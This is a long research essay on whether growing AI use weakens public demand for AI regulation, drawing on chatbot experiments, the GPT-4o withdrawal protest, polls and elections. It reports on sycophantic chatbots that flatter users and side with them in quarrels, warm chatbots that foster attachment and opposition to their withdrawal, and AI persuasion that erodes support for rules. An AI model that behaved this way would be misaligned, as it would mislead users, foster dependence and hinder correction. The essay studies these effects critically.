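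Private conversations may also make it harder for people to act together. When officials ordered the removal of the dish in Marienberg, thousands of households faced the same loss at once, and the order set off mass protests. If an AI system slowly gets worse, or more manipulative, in a different way for each user, each may take it for a personal disappointment. If it improves in a different way for each user, they may likewise see the improvement as personal.

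The Italian study suggests that the largest effects may take the longest to appear, since the children who watched Mediaset in 1985 couldn't vote until the mid-1990s or later. A child who was eight when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 will first be able to vote in most countries around 2032. That generation will be harder to study, because Durante and colleagues could infer from the terrain which towns had a signal. Researchers will need records of which children used AI systems and for what, and a comparison group of children who didn't use them. School bans on AI could provide the comparison group if someone starts collecting data while the bans are in force.

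## Studies of people who use AI systems

Two large experiments, one on flattery and one on friendliness, varied how a chatbot treated people and tested whether they wanted more of it. They found that people can want more of a chatbot that does them no good or impairs their judgement. Neither experiment measured political behaviour, so the best evidence on whether this desire leads people to resist correction comes from OpenAI's withdrawal of a popular model.

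### Chatbots that take the user's side

Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it flatters its users or agrees with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that across 11 leading models, AI approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.

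They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half of the chatbots endorsed what the person had done, and half disapproved. People who got the endorsing version came away more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and rated their own likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

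The effects on judgement were larger in the two experiments that used imaginary quarrels. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. Participants who believed a human had written the reply rated it higher than those who thought it came from an AI, but flattery swayed both groups equally, so labelling a chatbot as an AI is unlikely to protect its users.

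The experiments had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the difference in ratings may therefore come from people disliking a chatbot that tells them off. The participants also had only one conversation and reported what they intended to do, so nobody knows how many would have come back.

Most people liked being told they were right long before chatbots existed, so this isn't an adapted preference. The experiments show that political feedback can also fail when people want the same things as before but don't notice the harm. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and someone who thinks they got impartial advice sees no reason to complain. The thumbs-up ratings in *Who's in Charge?* have the same problem, because users gave them more often to conversations that might have disempowered them.

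Some of the harm also falls on people who didn't use the chatbot, such as the friend who never gets an apology. She has no fondness for the product to discourage her from complaining, but she could only guess that a chatbot was involved.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

To find out whether using AI systems creates a new want, researchers have to follow people for longer than one conversation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Henry Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults, a sample that matched the census, to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the internal workings of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, expressed feelings, confided in the user and claimed to have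 had experiences of their own. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the differences between groups can't come from lonely people choosing warmer chatbots.

The researchers wanted to know whether liking and wanting would separate, as they can in addiction, where people may crave something they enjoy less and less. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more than they had at first. They never found the warm versions more helpful than the cold ones.

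But people who talked to the warm versions grew more attached. They felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness increased over the month, mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. They were also about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future. In a second trial, 1,506 people had just one conversation, and a month later the chatbot's warmth had made no difference to how much they wanted a companion. The warm versions briefly improved people's mood, but a month of using them had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general wellbeing.

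This trial is the strongest evidence so far that AI use can create an acquired want. It also changes the case for the rising threshold in the simple model of harm and public demand. The model assumed that people enjoy a product more as they use it. In the trial, people enjoyed the warm chatbot less over time but minded losing it more, and a person's resistance to a new rule may depend more on how much they would mind the loss than on how much they enjoy the product.

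Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more but like it less over the month, which they call a sign of dependency. Some people would show this pattern by chance because ratings vary from week to week, and the 23% includes users of the cold versions, so comparing the warm and cold versions is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, it was one more for every 11. These effects are modest, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and the study lasted only a month.

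At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. The odds of this were about twice those in the single-conversation trial, although the researchers hadn't assigned people to the two trials at random. But on average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a warm chatbot than to a cold one. Because the study required participants to talk to the chatbot, the trial can't show how much they would have used it by choice.

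Attachment was strongest with the moderately warm versions, while the warmest put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that a typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the version that produced the most attachment, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023. A company that keeps adjusting its model to please users in short tests could therefore maximize attachment without aiming to.

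People can want to use a chatbot without depending on its judgement. Conversations about personal problems made people rely on the chatbot more than conversations about politics did, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. But the measure of reliance counts both acting on the chatbot's advice and merely wanting to discuss a problem with it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, reserve "delegation" for cases where someone bases an important decision on an AI's answer with little checking or thought. They conclude that existing studies haven't established that this is widespread, since most of them measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use. A rise in use could mean that more people ask for a second opinion.

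### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying customers, within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*.

OpenAI (2026) said that some of these customers had wanted more time to move their work, such as creative brainstorming, and had preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The company built more warmth into GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and let users adjust it. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. Developers could still use a version of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

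*The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts how users protested when the companion app Replika suddenly removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Users grieved so intensely that moderators of the app's Reddit forum pinned suicide hotlines, and the company later restored the feature for existing users.

Pang and colleagues also write that "millions" called for GPT-4o's return, but the protest appears to have been much smaller. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. That count excludes replies, reposts, deleted posts and complaints made elsewhere. The posts had 58 million views, but many of those were probably repeat views by the same people.

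OpenAI reported that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by the end of January. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* converts this to about 800,000 people, though OpenAI gave only the percentage. The percentage understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI counted all users but had restored the model only for paying customers. Even so, most people who had talked to GPT-4o when it was the default seem to have accepted a replacement.

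The protest succeeded in August and failed in February, although Wu found more posts in February. By February, OpenAI had given two weeks' notice and could offer warmer successors, and few people still used the old model. The case doesn't show which of these mattered most. In August, a small group with a strong acquired want made the company retreat, at least for six months, much as residents of Marienberg who wanted to keep their satellite dish made East German officials give way.

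### What the protesters asked for

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts by 381 accounts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% said people had built their work around it. Some posts did both, and many did neither. One user told OpenAI, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

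Posts that complained about losing a choice were almost twice as likely as other posts to use the language of rights, consent or a say in decisions (28% compared with 15%), but not reliably more likely to express grief. So the protest became political mainly where people felt a company had forced something on them. Jedlička expects this kind of reactance to protect societies from gradual disempowerment, but here people were defending their access to an AI system. Lai's data are a snapshot, so they can't show that the loss of choice caused the political language.

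Wu found a similar pattern in a larger collection of posts. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% the rights of users. (A post could count towards two reasons.) Among the posts clear enough to classify by main subject, the most common subject, at 15%, was how OpenAI had handled the matter and whether users could trust the company. Only 2% were mainly about alternatives. The percentages are approximate because an AI model classified the posts and couldn't assign a subject to almost a quarter of them.

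These users demanded more control over the company, and some of their demands, such as a right to keep using a model or to be told when it changes, would need new regulation. But they also objected to safety measures. One of the movement's grievances was that ChatGPT might switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen, as OpenAI confirmed in September 2025. OpenAI had also presented lower emotional reliance as an improvement in GPT-5. A legal right to keep a model would therefore make it harder to withdraw one that was harming its users.

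Neither Lai nor Wu surveyed the protesters, so we can only guess how the protesters vote on AI legislation. One of the 30 people Pang and colleagues interviewed about their romances with AI did see companies and lawmakers as the same kind of threat. She described their power as an invisible hand "forever revising the terms of our belonging".

People would probably react more strongly to a law banning companion chatbots than they did to OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o. OpenAI left users with other models that did much the same, but a ban would remove those substitutes too, so the people who defended GPT-4o would have more to lose and more allies. On the other hand, a company can restore a product overnight to keep its customers, while a legislature also has to consider people who never used it.

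Critics of the #keep4o protest describe it as grief. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several generations of OpenAI's models, reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. It suggests that the protest was a reaction to losing an attachment rather than a considered judgement that the product had got worse. That probably fits many posts about lost friends, but it fits less well for users who had spent months building a business around GPT-4o's habits or who objected to a paid service changing without notice.

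### Companion users after the switch

In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) studied r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community of more than 75,000 members who mostly discuss romantic relationships with ChatGPT. They collected 41,867 posts and comments, scored the emotional tone of the words, and compared the trend before and after GPT-5 launched on 7 August 2025. Before the launch, the tone had slowly been getting more positive and more confident. Afterwards, members sounded more negative and less in control as the weeks passed. Posts sharing pictures and creative prompts fell sharply, while discussion of platform updates kept growing. Reactions to model changes and advice on coping with them made up a third of the discussion.

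The tone hardly changed on launch day, and the daily changes afterwards were very small. The researchers gathered the posts between October and December, so the later trend also covers the period when users learned that ChatGPT might switch models during emotional conversations. The trend may therefore reflect more than the arrival of GPT-5. Reddit's download limits also left the researchers with only part of the community's history.

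The researchers interviewed 13 people with AI companions and surveyed 43. None of the 13 had set out to fall in love with an AI. Several had first used it for job applications, work advice, or creative writing, and the relationship developed from there. They acquired the desire for a companion by using the product, but the companion also met older needs. Six said the AI gave them something emotionally that the people around them didn't, and eight volunteered that they were autistic or had ADHD, which some gave as a reason the relationship suited them. Calling these wants artificial would ignore what the participants had lacked beforehand.

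When updates changed their companions, many of these people saved past conversations, wrote instructions that restored the old personality, or moved the companion to another company's chatbot. A few welcomed GPT-5, and one said that the companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". Moving a companion lets people avoid a company's decision without campaigning against it. That may be why Lai found few stories of people moving in the #keep4o posts, since users who thought of their companion as part of GPT-4o itself had nowhere to take it. If so, making companions easier to move would reduce users' resistance to withdrawing a harmful model, but it would also help them escape a safety measure.

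The protest also qualifies the worry that private conversations with AI will make it harder for people to act together. Each #keep4o user had a different companion and a different history with it, yet thousands of them organised because one company changed all of the companions on the same day. If a change reached users one at a time over several years, they would have no shared date to organise around.

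### Companions and other people's influence

People often learn about a problem from someone they know. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companions could reduce human social influence, meaning that more of the influence on a person would come from AI systems and less from other people. Friends and relatives pass on the influence of hundreds of people we never meet. Someone who spends the evening with an AI companion gets less of this influence and has fewer chances to learn that a neighbour is worried about the same thing. Tom Davidson's hope that people will copy those who visibly flourish also depends on people seeing one another.

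Knox and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for and against it is weak. Kirk and colleagues found no change in social connection or loneliness after four weeks, but their participants talked to the chatbot for only 5 to 10 minutes a day. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed said their companion had made them more sociable with humans. But these people volunteered for the study, and the people a companion has isolated most may be the hardest to recruit.

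Knox and colleagues also propose that companions make users feel protective of them. They quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if they could no longer talk to it and wanted to be "sure she's ok". This could matter politically because it gives people a moral reason, besides their own loss, to oppose a shutdown. In the four-week trial, people who talked to the warm versions ended up about 5 points more inclined, on a 100-point scale, to believe that AI systems are really conscious, although most still thought they weren't. Whether or not that belief is mistaken, someone who holds it will see a rule that shuts down companions as cruelty to a friend, and evidence that companions harm their users won't remove that concern.

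### Persuasion

AI systems could also weaken demand for regulation by arguing against it. Such arguments change what people believe about a policy, so they could work on someone who uses a chatbot only for spreadsheets and has no emotional attachment to it.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports two survey experiments with 19,145 people, in which chatbots from four leading companies were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Some companies' models were more persuasive than others'.

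Persuasion might also lower demand without changing anyone's position. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, people discussed housing, immigration or economic policy with an AI that tried either to strengthen or to weaken their views. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that AI could make people more confident. A voter who becomes less sure of a rule but still supports it may give a pollster the same answer but be less willing to write to a politician. The same would apply to the rule's opponents, so the effect on the balance of pressure depends on who talks to the chatbot.

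None of this shows how far chatbots could move opinion about AI regulation. Many people have thought less about it than about immigration, which may make their views easier to change, but they may also distrust a chatbot that argues against rules for chatbots. Researchers could randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues for a specific AI rule, argues against it, or discusses something else, and ask them about the rule again some weeks later. They should also test the ordinary versions of leading chatbots, because a model could favor one side without anyone instructing it to.

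### Telling an acquired want from a useful product

Usefulness can explain most growth in AI use. If a chatbot saves someone an hour a day, they will object to losing it, as they would to losing a washing machine. The argument about adapted preferences depends on whether people's attachment to a product grows faster than its benefit to them. Surveys that measure only whether people like the product can't show this.

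*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) describes preferences as having layers, from momentary urges, through practical goals and a person's sense of identity, to lasting values. A user can want to open an app tonight and also want to be someone who opens it less. Clicks and ratings mostly record the momentary layer. The students who kept using TikTok but would have preferred that it didn't exist are an example of a conflict between layers.

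Researchers could combine several measurements to tell the two apart:

| Measurement | If attachment follows benefit | If attachment has outgrown benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Track enjoyment, usefulness and sadness at losing the product separately | They rise and fall together | Sadness at losing it rises while the others stay flat or fall |
| Take the product away for a month, then ask again | People still miss it for particular tasks, and do those tasks worse | The longing fades, and nothing else in their lives has got worse |
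| Offer a substitute that independent judges rate as equally good | Most people accept it | People reject it because it isn't the one they know |
| Show people how the product has affected them | They want it as much as before | Some want it less, or want help to use it less |

Each test can mislead. People also grieve for a lost friend, and the friendship wasn't worthless just because the grief fades. Someone may reject a substitute because it is worse in a way the judges missed. The tests are more convincing together, and when researchers assign AI use at random, as Kirk and colleagues did.

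A trial like theirs could also test the political claim directly. Researchers could ask participants before the first conversation and after the last whether they support a particular rule, such as a limit on how strongly companion chatbots may express affection. If the argument from adapted preferences is right, support will fall further among people who talk to the warm version than among those who talk to the cold one. The researchers should ask again a few months after access ends, since a brief fall in support would matter much less than one that lasted until an election.

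## Polls, elections and laws on AI and social media

Until someone runs such a trial, opinion polls are a rougher test of the prediction that support for regulating AI falls as AI use grows. The United States is a good place for this test because AI use has spread quickly there since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and pollsters have kept asking some of the same questions.

### Use and concern since 2022

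*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people conducted in February, found that 49% of US adults use AI chatbots, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. The share who use ChatGPT rose from 18% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Pew changed its wording in 2026, so the exact increases are uncertain, but the direction is clear.

Pew also asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) lists the results since 2021. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, 38% were mainly concerned. By August 2023 it was 52%, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% ever since. The latest survey, in June 2026, covered 3,488 adults and had a margin of error of 1.8 points. (The 2021 figure, 37%, comes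 from a longer question that also explained what AI was.)

Concern jumped when fewer than one in five adults had tried ChatGPT, and it didn't fall over the next three years while the share using it more than doubled. If people's preferences were adapting as predicted, concern should have fallen. Getting used to AI may still have kept concern from rising further.

Polling by Bentley University and Gallup seemed to fit adaptation until 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while trust in businesses to use AI responsibly improved. In 2026, the share who saw more harm than good rose to 39%, and trust fell from 31% to 27%. Meanwhile, 70% called themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The reversal is a reason to distrust any single year's change,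 including the latest one.

### Support for rules

People can worry about AI without wanting the government to act, so concern is an imperfect measure of support for regulation. Polls on regulation itself show large majorities in favour. In 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US technology policy organisation, asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Eighty per cent said yes, and 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Support was 88% among Democrats and 79% among both Republicans and independents. In July 2026 Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that, among 1,690 adults, 89% would make companies disclose the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems and 80% would let the federal government block a risky one.

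The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania surveyed 1,330 people in early 2026, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, including 53% of Republicans. Wlezien used the same kind of question, so the share could fall either because using AI had lowered how much regulation people want or because they thought the government had already acted. Gallup's question comes closer to measuring how much regulation people want, since it is about what they would keep even if they had to give something up.

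Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), a collection of polls compiled by an advocacy group that favours regulation, reports that 72% of Americans wanted more regulation of the AI industry in a YouGov poll of September 2024. Annenberg's figure of 65%, from a year and a half later, is seven points lower, but this may not reflect a decline because the questions differ, and people may answer "more regulation" and "too little" differently on the same day. Pollsters have tracked concern about AI much better than support for regulating it, although support is more relevant here.

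Poll results also depend on the options offered. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) reports a poll of 1,007 likely voters. They chose mandatory standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%, and over an outright ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. When the choice was between a temporary ban and no rules, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%. The institute campaigns for AI safety rules, so it has an interest in these results, but a Fox News poll reported in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) points the same way.

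People in several other countries also tend to favor regulating AI. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US, asking how strongly they agreed that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7. Average agreement was well above the midpoint in every country. It was highest in China, the UK and the US, and lowest in South Africa and India.

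Because it is easy to agree that AI needs regulation, Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. This let the researchers measure how much each feature affected the choice. People chose proposals aimed at safety roughly 56% of the time and those aimed at innovation roughly 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. That gap was about four times as large as the gaps for the other two features. People preferred safety in every country, though the Chinese result was too weak to rule out chance, and whether the proposal concerned work, policing or war.

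Left-right ideology and trust in government made no reliable difference to support for regulation. Seeing AI as risky did make a difference, as did knowing more about AI, which raised support. The finding on knowledge counts against the idea that people accept AI more as they become familiar with it, although knowing about AI isn't the same as using it. The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether support is growing or shrinking. Lundgren and Tallberg expect opinion to change as people experience the effects of AI.

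### Users, non-users and age

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can easily give the false impression that use changes opinion, because people who already like AI may be more likely to start using it. Suppose that 40 people in a town of 100 like AI and 60 are wary of it. When a chatbot becomes available, 30 of those who like AI and 20 of the wary ones start using it. A pollster then finds that 60% of users like AI but only 20% of non-users do, even though nobody has changed their mind.

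Researchers call this selection, as opposed to exposure, where use itself alters opinion. A single survey can't separate the two because it records use and opinion at the same moment. Comparing heavy and light users has the same problem, since the keenest people use AI most. Selection leaves the total for the whole town at 40%, so the national trend is a better test than a gap between groups. The national figure can still move for other reasons, such as a run of bad news.

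A better design would follow the same people for several years and check whether those who start using AI change their views more than those who don't. Pew comes close because it draws its samples from a standing group of respondents it can question again, but its published trends compare totals from different years and don't show how each person's answers changed. Even a study that followed the same people would have to account for other changes in their lives. If someone takes up AI after starting a new job, the job could be what changed their views.

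Comparing age groups over time is a partial substitute. The table combines Pew's figures on chatbot use, from *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), with its figures on concern, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

| Age | Use chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Mainly concerned, 2024 | Mainly concerned, 2026 |
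|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 59% | 59% |

If use reduced concern, concern should have fallen most where use grew most. But use grew most among people aged 30 to 49, and their concern rose slightly. People under 30 use chatbots more than anyone else, and their concern rose by 16 points. Only people aged 50 to 64 fit the prediction. Their use grew by 17 points and their concern fell by nine, or by 12 if measured from 2023. That fall is probably too large to be chance, and its cause would be worth investigating.

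Worry about jobs seems to explain part of the rise among the young. McClain and Park report that 73% of adults under 30 expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Jedlička objects that people don't come to like being unemployed, and the same seems true of fearing unemployment. Young people may use chatbots every day because everyone they compete with does, without coming to like them any more.

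Other polls show a different pattern by age. The AI Policy Institute found that concern rose with age, from 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 to 73% among those 65 and over. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults in May and found younger people somewhat less likely to expect AI to reduce jobs. It suggested that this may be because they are more familiar with AI. The questions differed, and likely voters under 35 may not resemble other people their age. But the CBS News explanation is for a difference found in a single survey, and the Pew trend is evidence against it, since use and concern rose together among young adults.

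Most people also use AI in ways that shouldn't create much attachment. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information and 38% of employed adults use them for work, while 10% of adults use them for emotional support and 4% for companionship. Three in ten adults, or about six in ten users, say chatbots help their productivity, but 8% of adults say chatbots help their happiness. Acquired wants should weaken demand for rules on companions more than for other rules, but so few people use companions that their opinions would barely change a national poll. Among adults under 30, 20% use chatbots for emotional support and 7% for companionship, so pollsters could soon find enough of them to ask about a rule on companion apps.

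Three and a half years of fast growth in AI use, to about half of all adults, did not lower concern about AI in general. Defenders of the adaptation argument can still claim that the effect is yet to come, but they now have to specify a product, a group of users and a date.

### Popular measures and decided votes

Four in five people may support a measure even though almost none of them would change their vote over it. In the Fox News poll, 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. But people readily call a problem urgent when a pollster asks about that problem alone. Politicians care about how the issue ranks against prices, health care or immigration, because voters have to rank these issues in an election.

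The US midterm elections of November 2026 were the first in which AI was a prominent issue, and Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. A few days earlier, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a poll in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Observers disagree about how much such views affected the result.

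WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing for companies, calls AI "a newly prominent issue". Candidates in both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), written for the AI newsletter Transformer the morning after the vote, says AI did not seem to decide people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures.

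These two readings conflict less than they seem to, because WilmerHale describes what candidates talked about and Hashim describes what moved voters. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) takes a position in between and suggests that AI probably touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and the sense that government serves the rich. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* goes further and credits the Democrats' victories partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology.

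An NBC exit poll, reported in Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), seems to support the stronger reading, since 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But a voter can have several major factors, and someone who would have voted Democratic anyway can sincerely name AI. The figure also combines AI with data centres, which people may oppose for reasons unrelated to what AI does. Groups that spent money against the AI industry's allies saw all their targets lose, but Gage warns that most were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans.

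Ballot measures give a cleaner test because voters answer a single question. Voters went against the data centre industry in 40 of 41 local measures, in some places adopting moratoriums or outright bans. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Merchant (2026) notes in *A generative election* that Democrats in more than 130 federal and state governors' races also ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, so the issue wasn't confined to a few towns.

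This is the strongest evidence that people will act against the AI industry when they get the chance. However, it shows little about acquired wants, because users can vote this way without giving up anything they enjoy. Someone in Ohio can vote to keep a data centre out of the county and still use ChatGPT that evening, because the computers that run it are elsewhere. Support for a ban may also depend on having no milder choice. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for banning local data centres fell from 57% to 38% when respondents could choose safety standards instead.

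Politicians respond to what they think voters want, so how they interpret an election can matter as much as why people voted as they did. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, the Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed AI guardrails and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. She stands to benefit from that interpretation, but if enough of her colleagues share it, it will have much the same effect as if it were true. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill within months that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, though President Trump would still have to sign it. If he is right, political feedback will have worked on an issue that decided few votes.

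### Social media age limits

Social media is the nearest example of a society reversing course on a product long after adopting it. In November 2024 Australia's parliament passed a law that requires platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to A$49.5 million, while children and their parents face no penalty. The law took effect on 10 December 2025, 19 years after Facebook opened to the general public and 15 years after Instagram launched.

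Parents, newspapers and politicians led the campaign. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media were damaging children's mental health, and Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, said he acted after his wife read the book. News Corp's Australian papers campaigned for an age limit while the company was in dispute with Meta over payment for news. Shortly before the vote, a YouGov poll found that 77% of Australians supported the limit.

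So demand for correction can survive, or revive, after nearly two decades of heavy use. Most Australian adults use social media, which means many of the 77% who wanted a rule were users themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues' experiments suggest why users would want one. A child who is the only one in the class without an account misses out, so a parent may hesitate to be the only one forbidding it but welcome a rule that covers everyone.

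The law did not require those adults to give anything up, though, and the people who lost their accounts were too young to vote. A limit on adults' own use would test whether acquired wants block reform, but Australia's parliament never considered one. The case shows that a public can correct a harm to people it feels responsible for, but it gives less reason to expect that voters will correct a harm to themselves. Rules on children's use of AI companions are therefore likely to come well before any rule on adults' use.

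Early evidence on compliance is mixed. In January 2026 the Australian government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts, which is more than the number of Australians aged 8 to 15, because many children had several accounts. The figure doesn't show how many children signed up again with a false age, used a parent's account, or moved to apps that the law doesn't cover.

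Other governments followed quickly. Denmark's government announced an agreement on a minimum age of 15 in November 2025, Malaysia announced a minimum age of 16, and France's National Assembly voted for a limit of 15 in January 2026. Once one country had acted, campaigners elsewhere could point to a place where children lived without social media accounts, and that kind of comparison can undo a shifted baseline.

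If AI followed the same timetable, the first comparable reversal would come between 2037 and 2041. One case can't establish a typical delay, and politicians have taken up AI much sooner than they took up social media. The delay matters mainly because of lock-in. Children's use of Instagram could still be undone after 15 years because a company can close accounts immediately, but a council that has let AI systems run its budget for that long may no longer employ anyone who can run it.

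### Resignation

High support for rules can also coexist with rising use because people have resigned themselves to AI. Nora Draper and Joseph Turow's *The Corporate Cultivation of Digital Resignation* (2019) describes a similar resignation about personal data, in which people want to control what companies know about them but feel unable to. It argues that companies encourage this feeling, for example with privacy policies too vague or full of jargon for anyone to use. In a survey of 1,506 Americans that Turow led in 2015, 58% wanted control over what marketers could learn about them but had come to accept that they had little.

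People describe AI in similar terms. In August 2024, about six in ten US adults told Pew they had little or no control over whether AI was used in their lives, and more than half wanted more control. Some of the growth in AI use is also not really a choice. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Search engines show these summaries to people who never asked for them, so reading them does not necessarily mean that people have come to want them.

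Many also doubt that regulation would help. In the same survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024. In the Verasight poll, 43% thought rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they would mainly protect the public. Yet majorities still want rules, which fits resignation much better than it fits adapted preferences.

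However, part of this doubt comes from party politics. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats who lacked confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the Republican share fell from 70% to 61%. Much of the distrust therefore looks like a judgement of whoever is in power, since people who had given up on regulation wouldn't change their minds when their own party took office.

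The best way to detect resignation is to watch what people do when acting is easy and likely to work. The data centre measures gave voters such a chance, and they took it, which makes it hard to describe Americans as generally resigned about AI. But these voters were already at the polls for other reasons, so voting against a data centre took only a few seconds. Pressing Congress for rules on AI companions, or refusing an AI system that an employer has introduced, takes far more effort. A person could vote against a data centre in November and still feel helpless about everything else about AI.

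Irwin and colleagues expect voters in 2028 to judge whether politicians managed to do anything about AI. If Congress does nothing, people should become more resigned. Polls should still find high support for regulation, but people should vote, write to politicians and protest over it less. If Congress passes strong rules and people notice, fewer of them should say that the government has done too little. Habituation could cause the same drop, so pollsters will need to ask in every poll, starting before the rules change, what rules people think exist and whether they want more.

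## Who would still object, and whether a minority is enough

Even if most people came to like what AI systems supply, some would still object. If the argument from adapted preferences is right, they will be too weak to force a change. The November 2026 votes that rejected data centres can't settle whether this is true, because the objectors were majorities in their own towns. A better test is whether a minority can win when most people are content.

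### Who has reason to keep objecting

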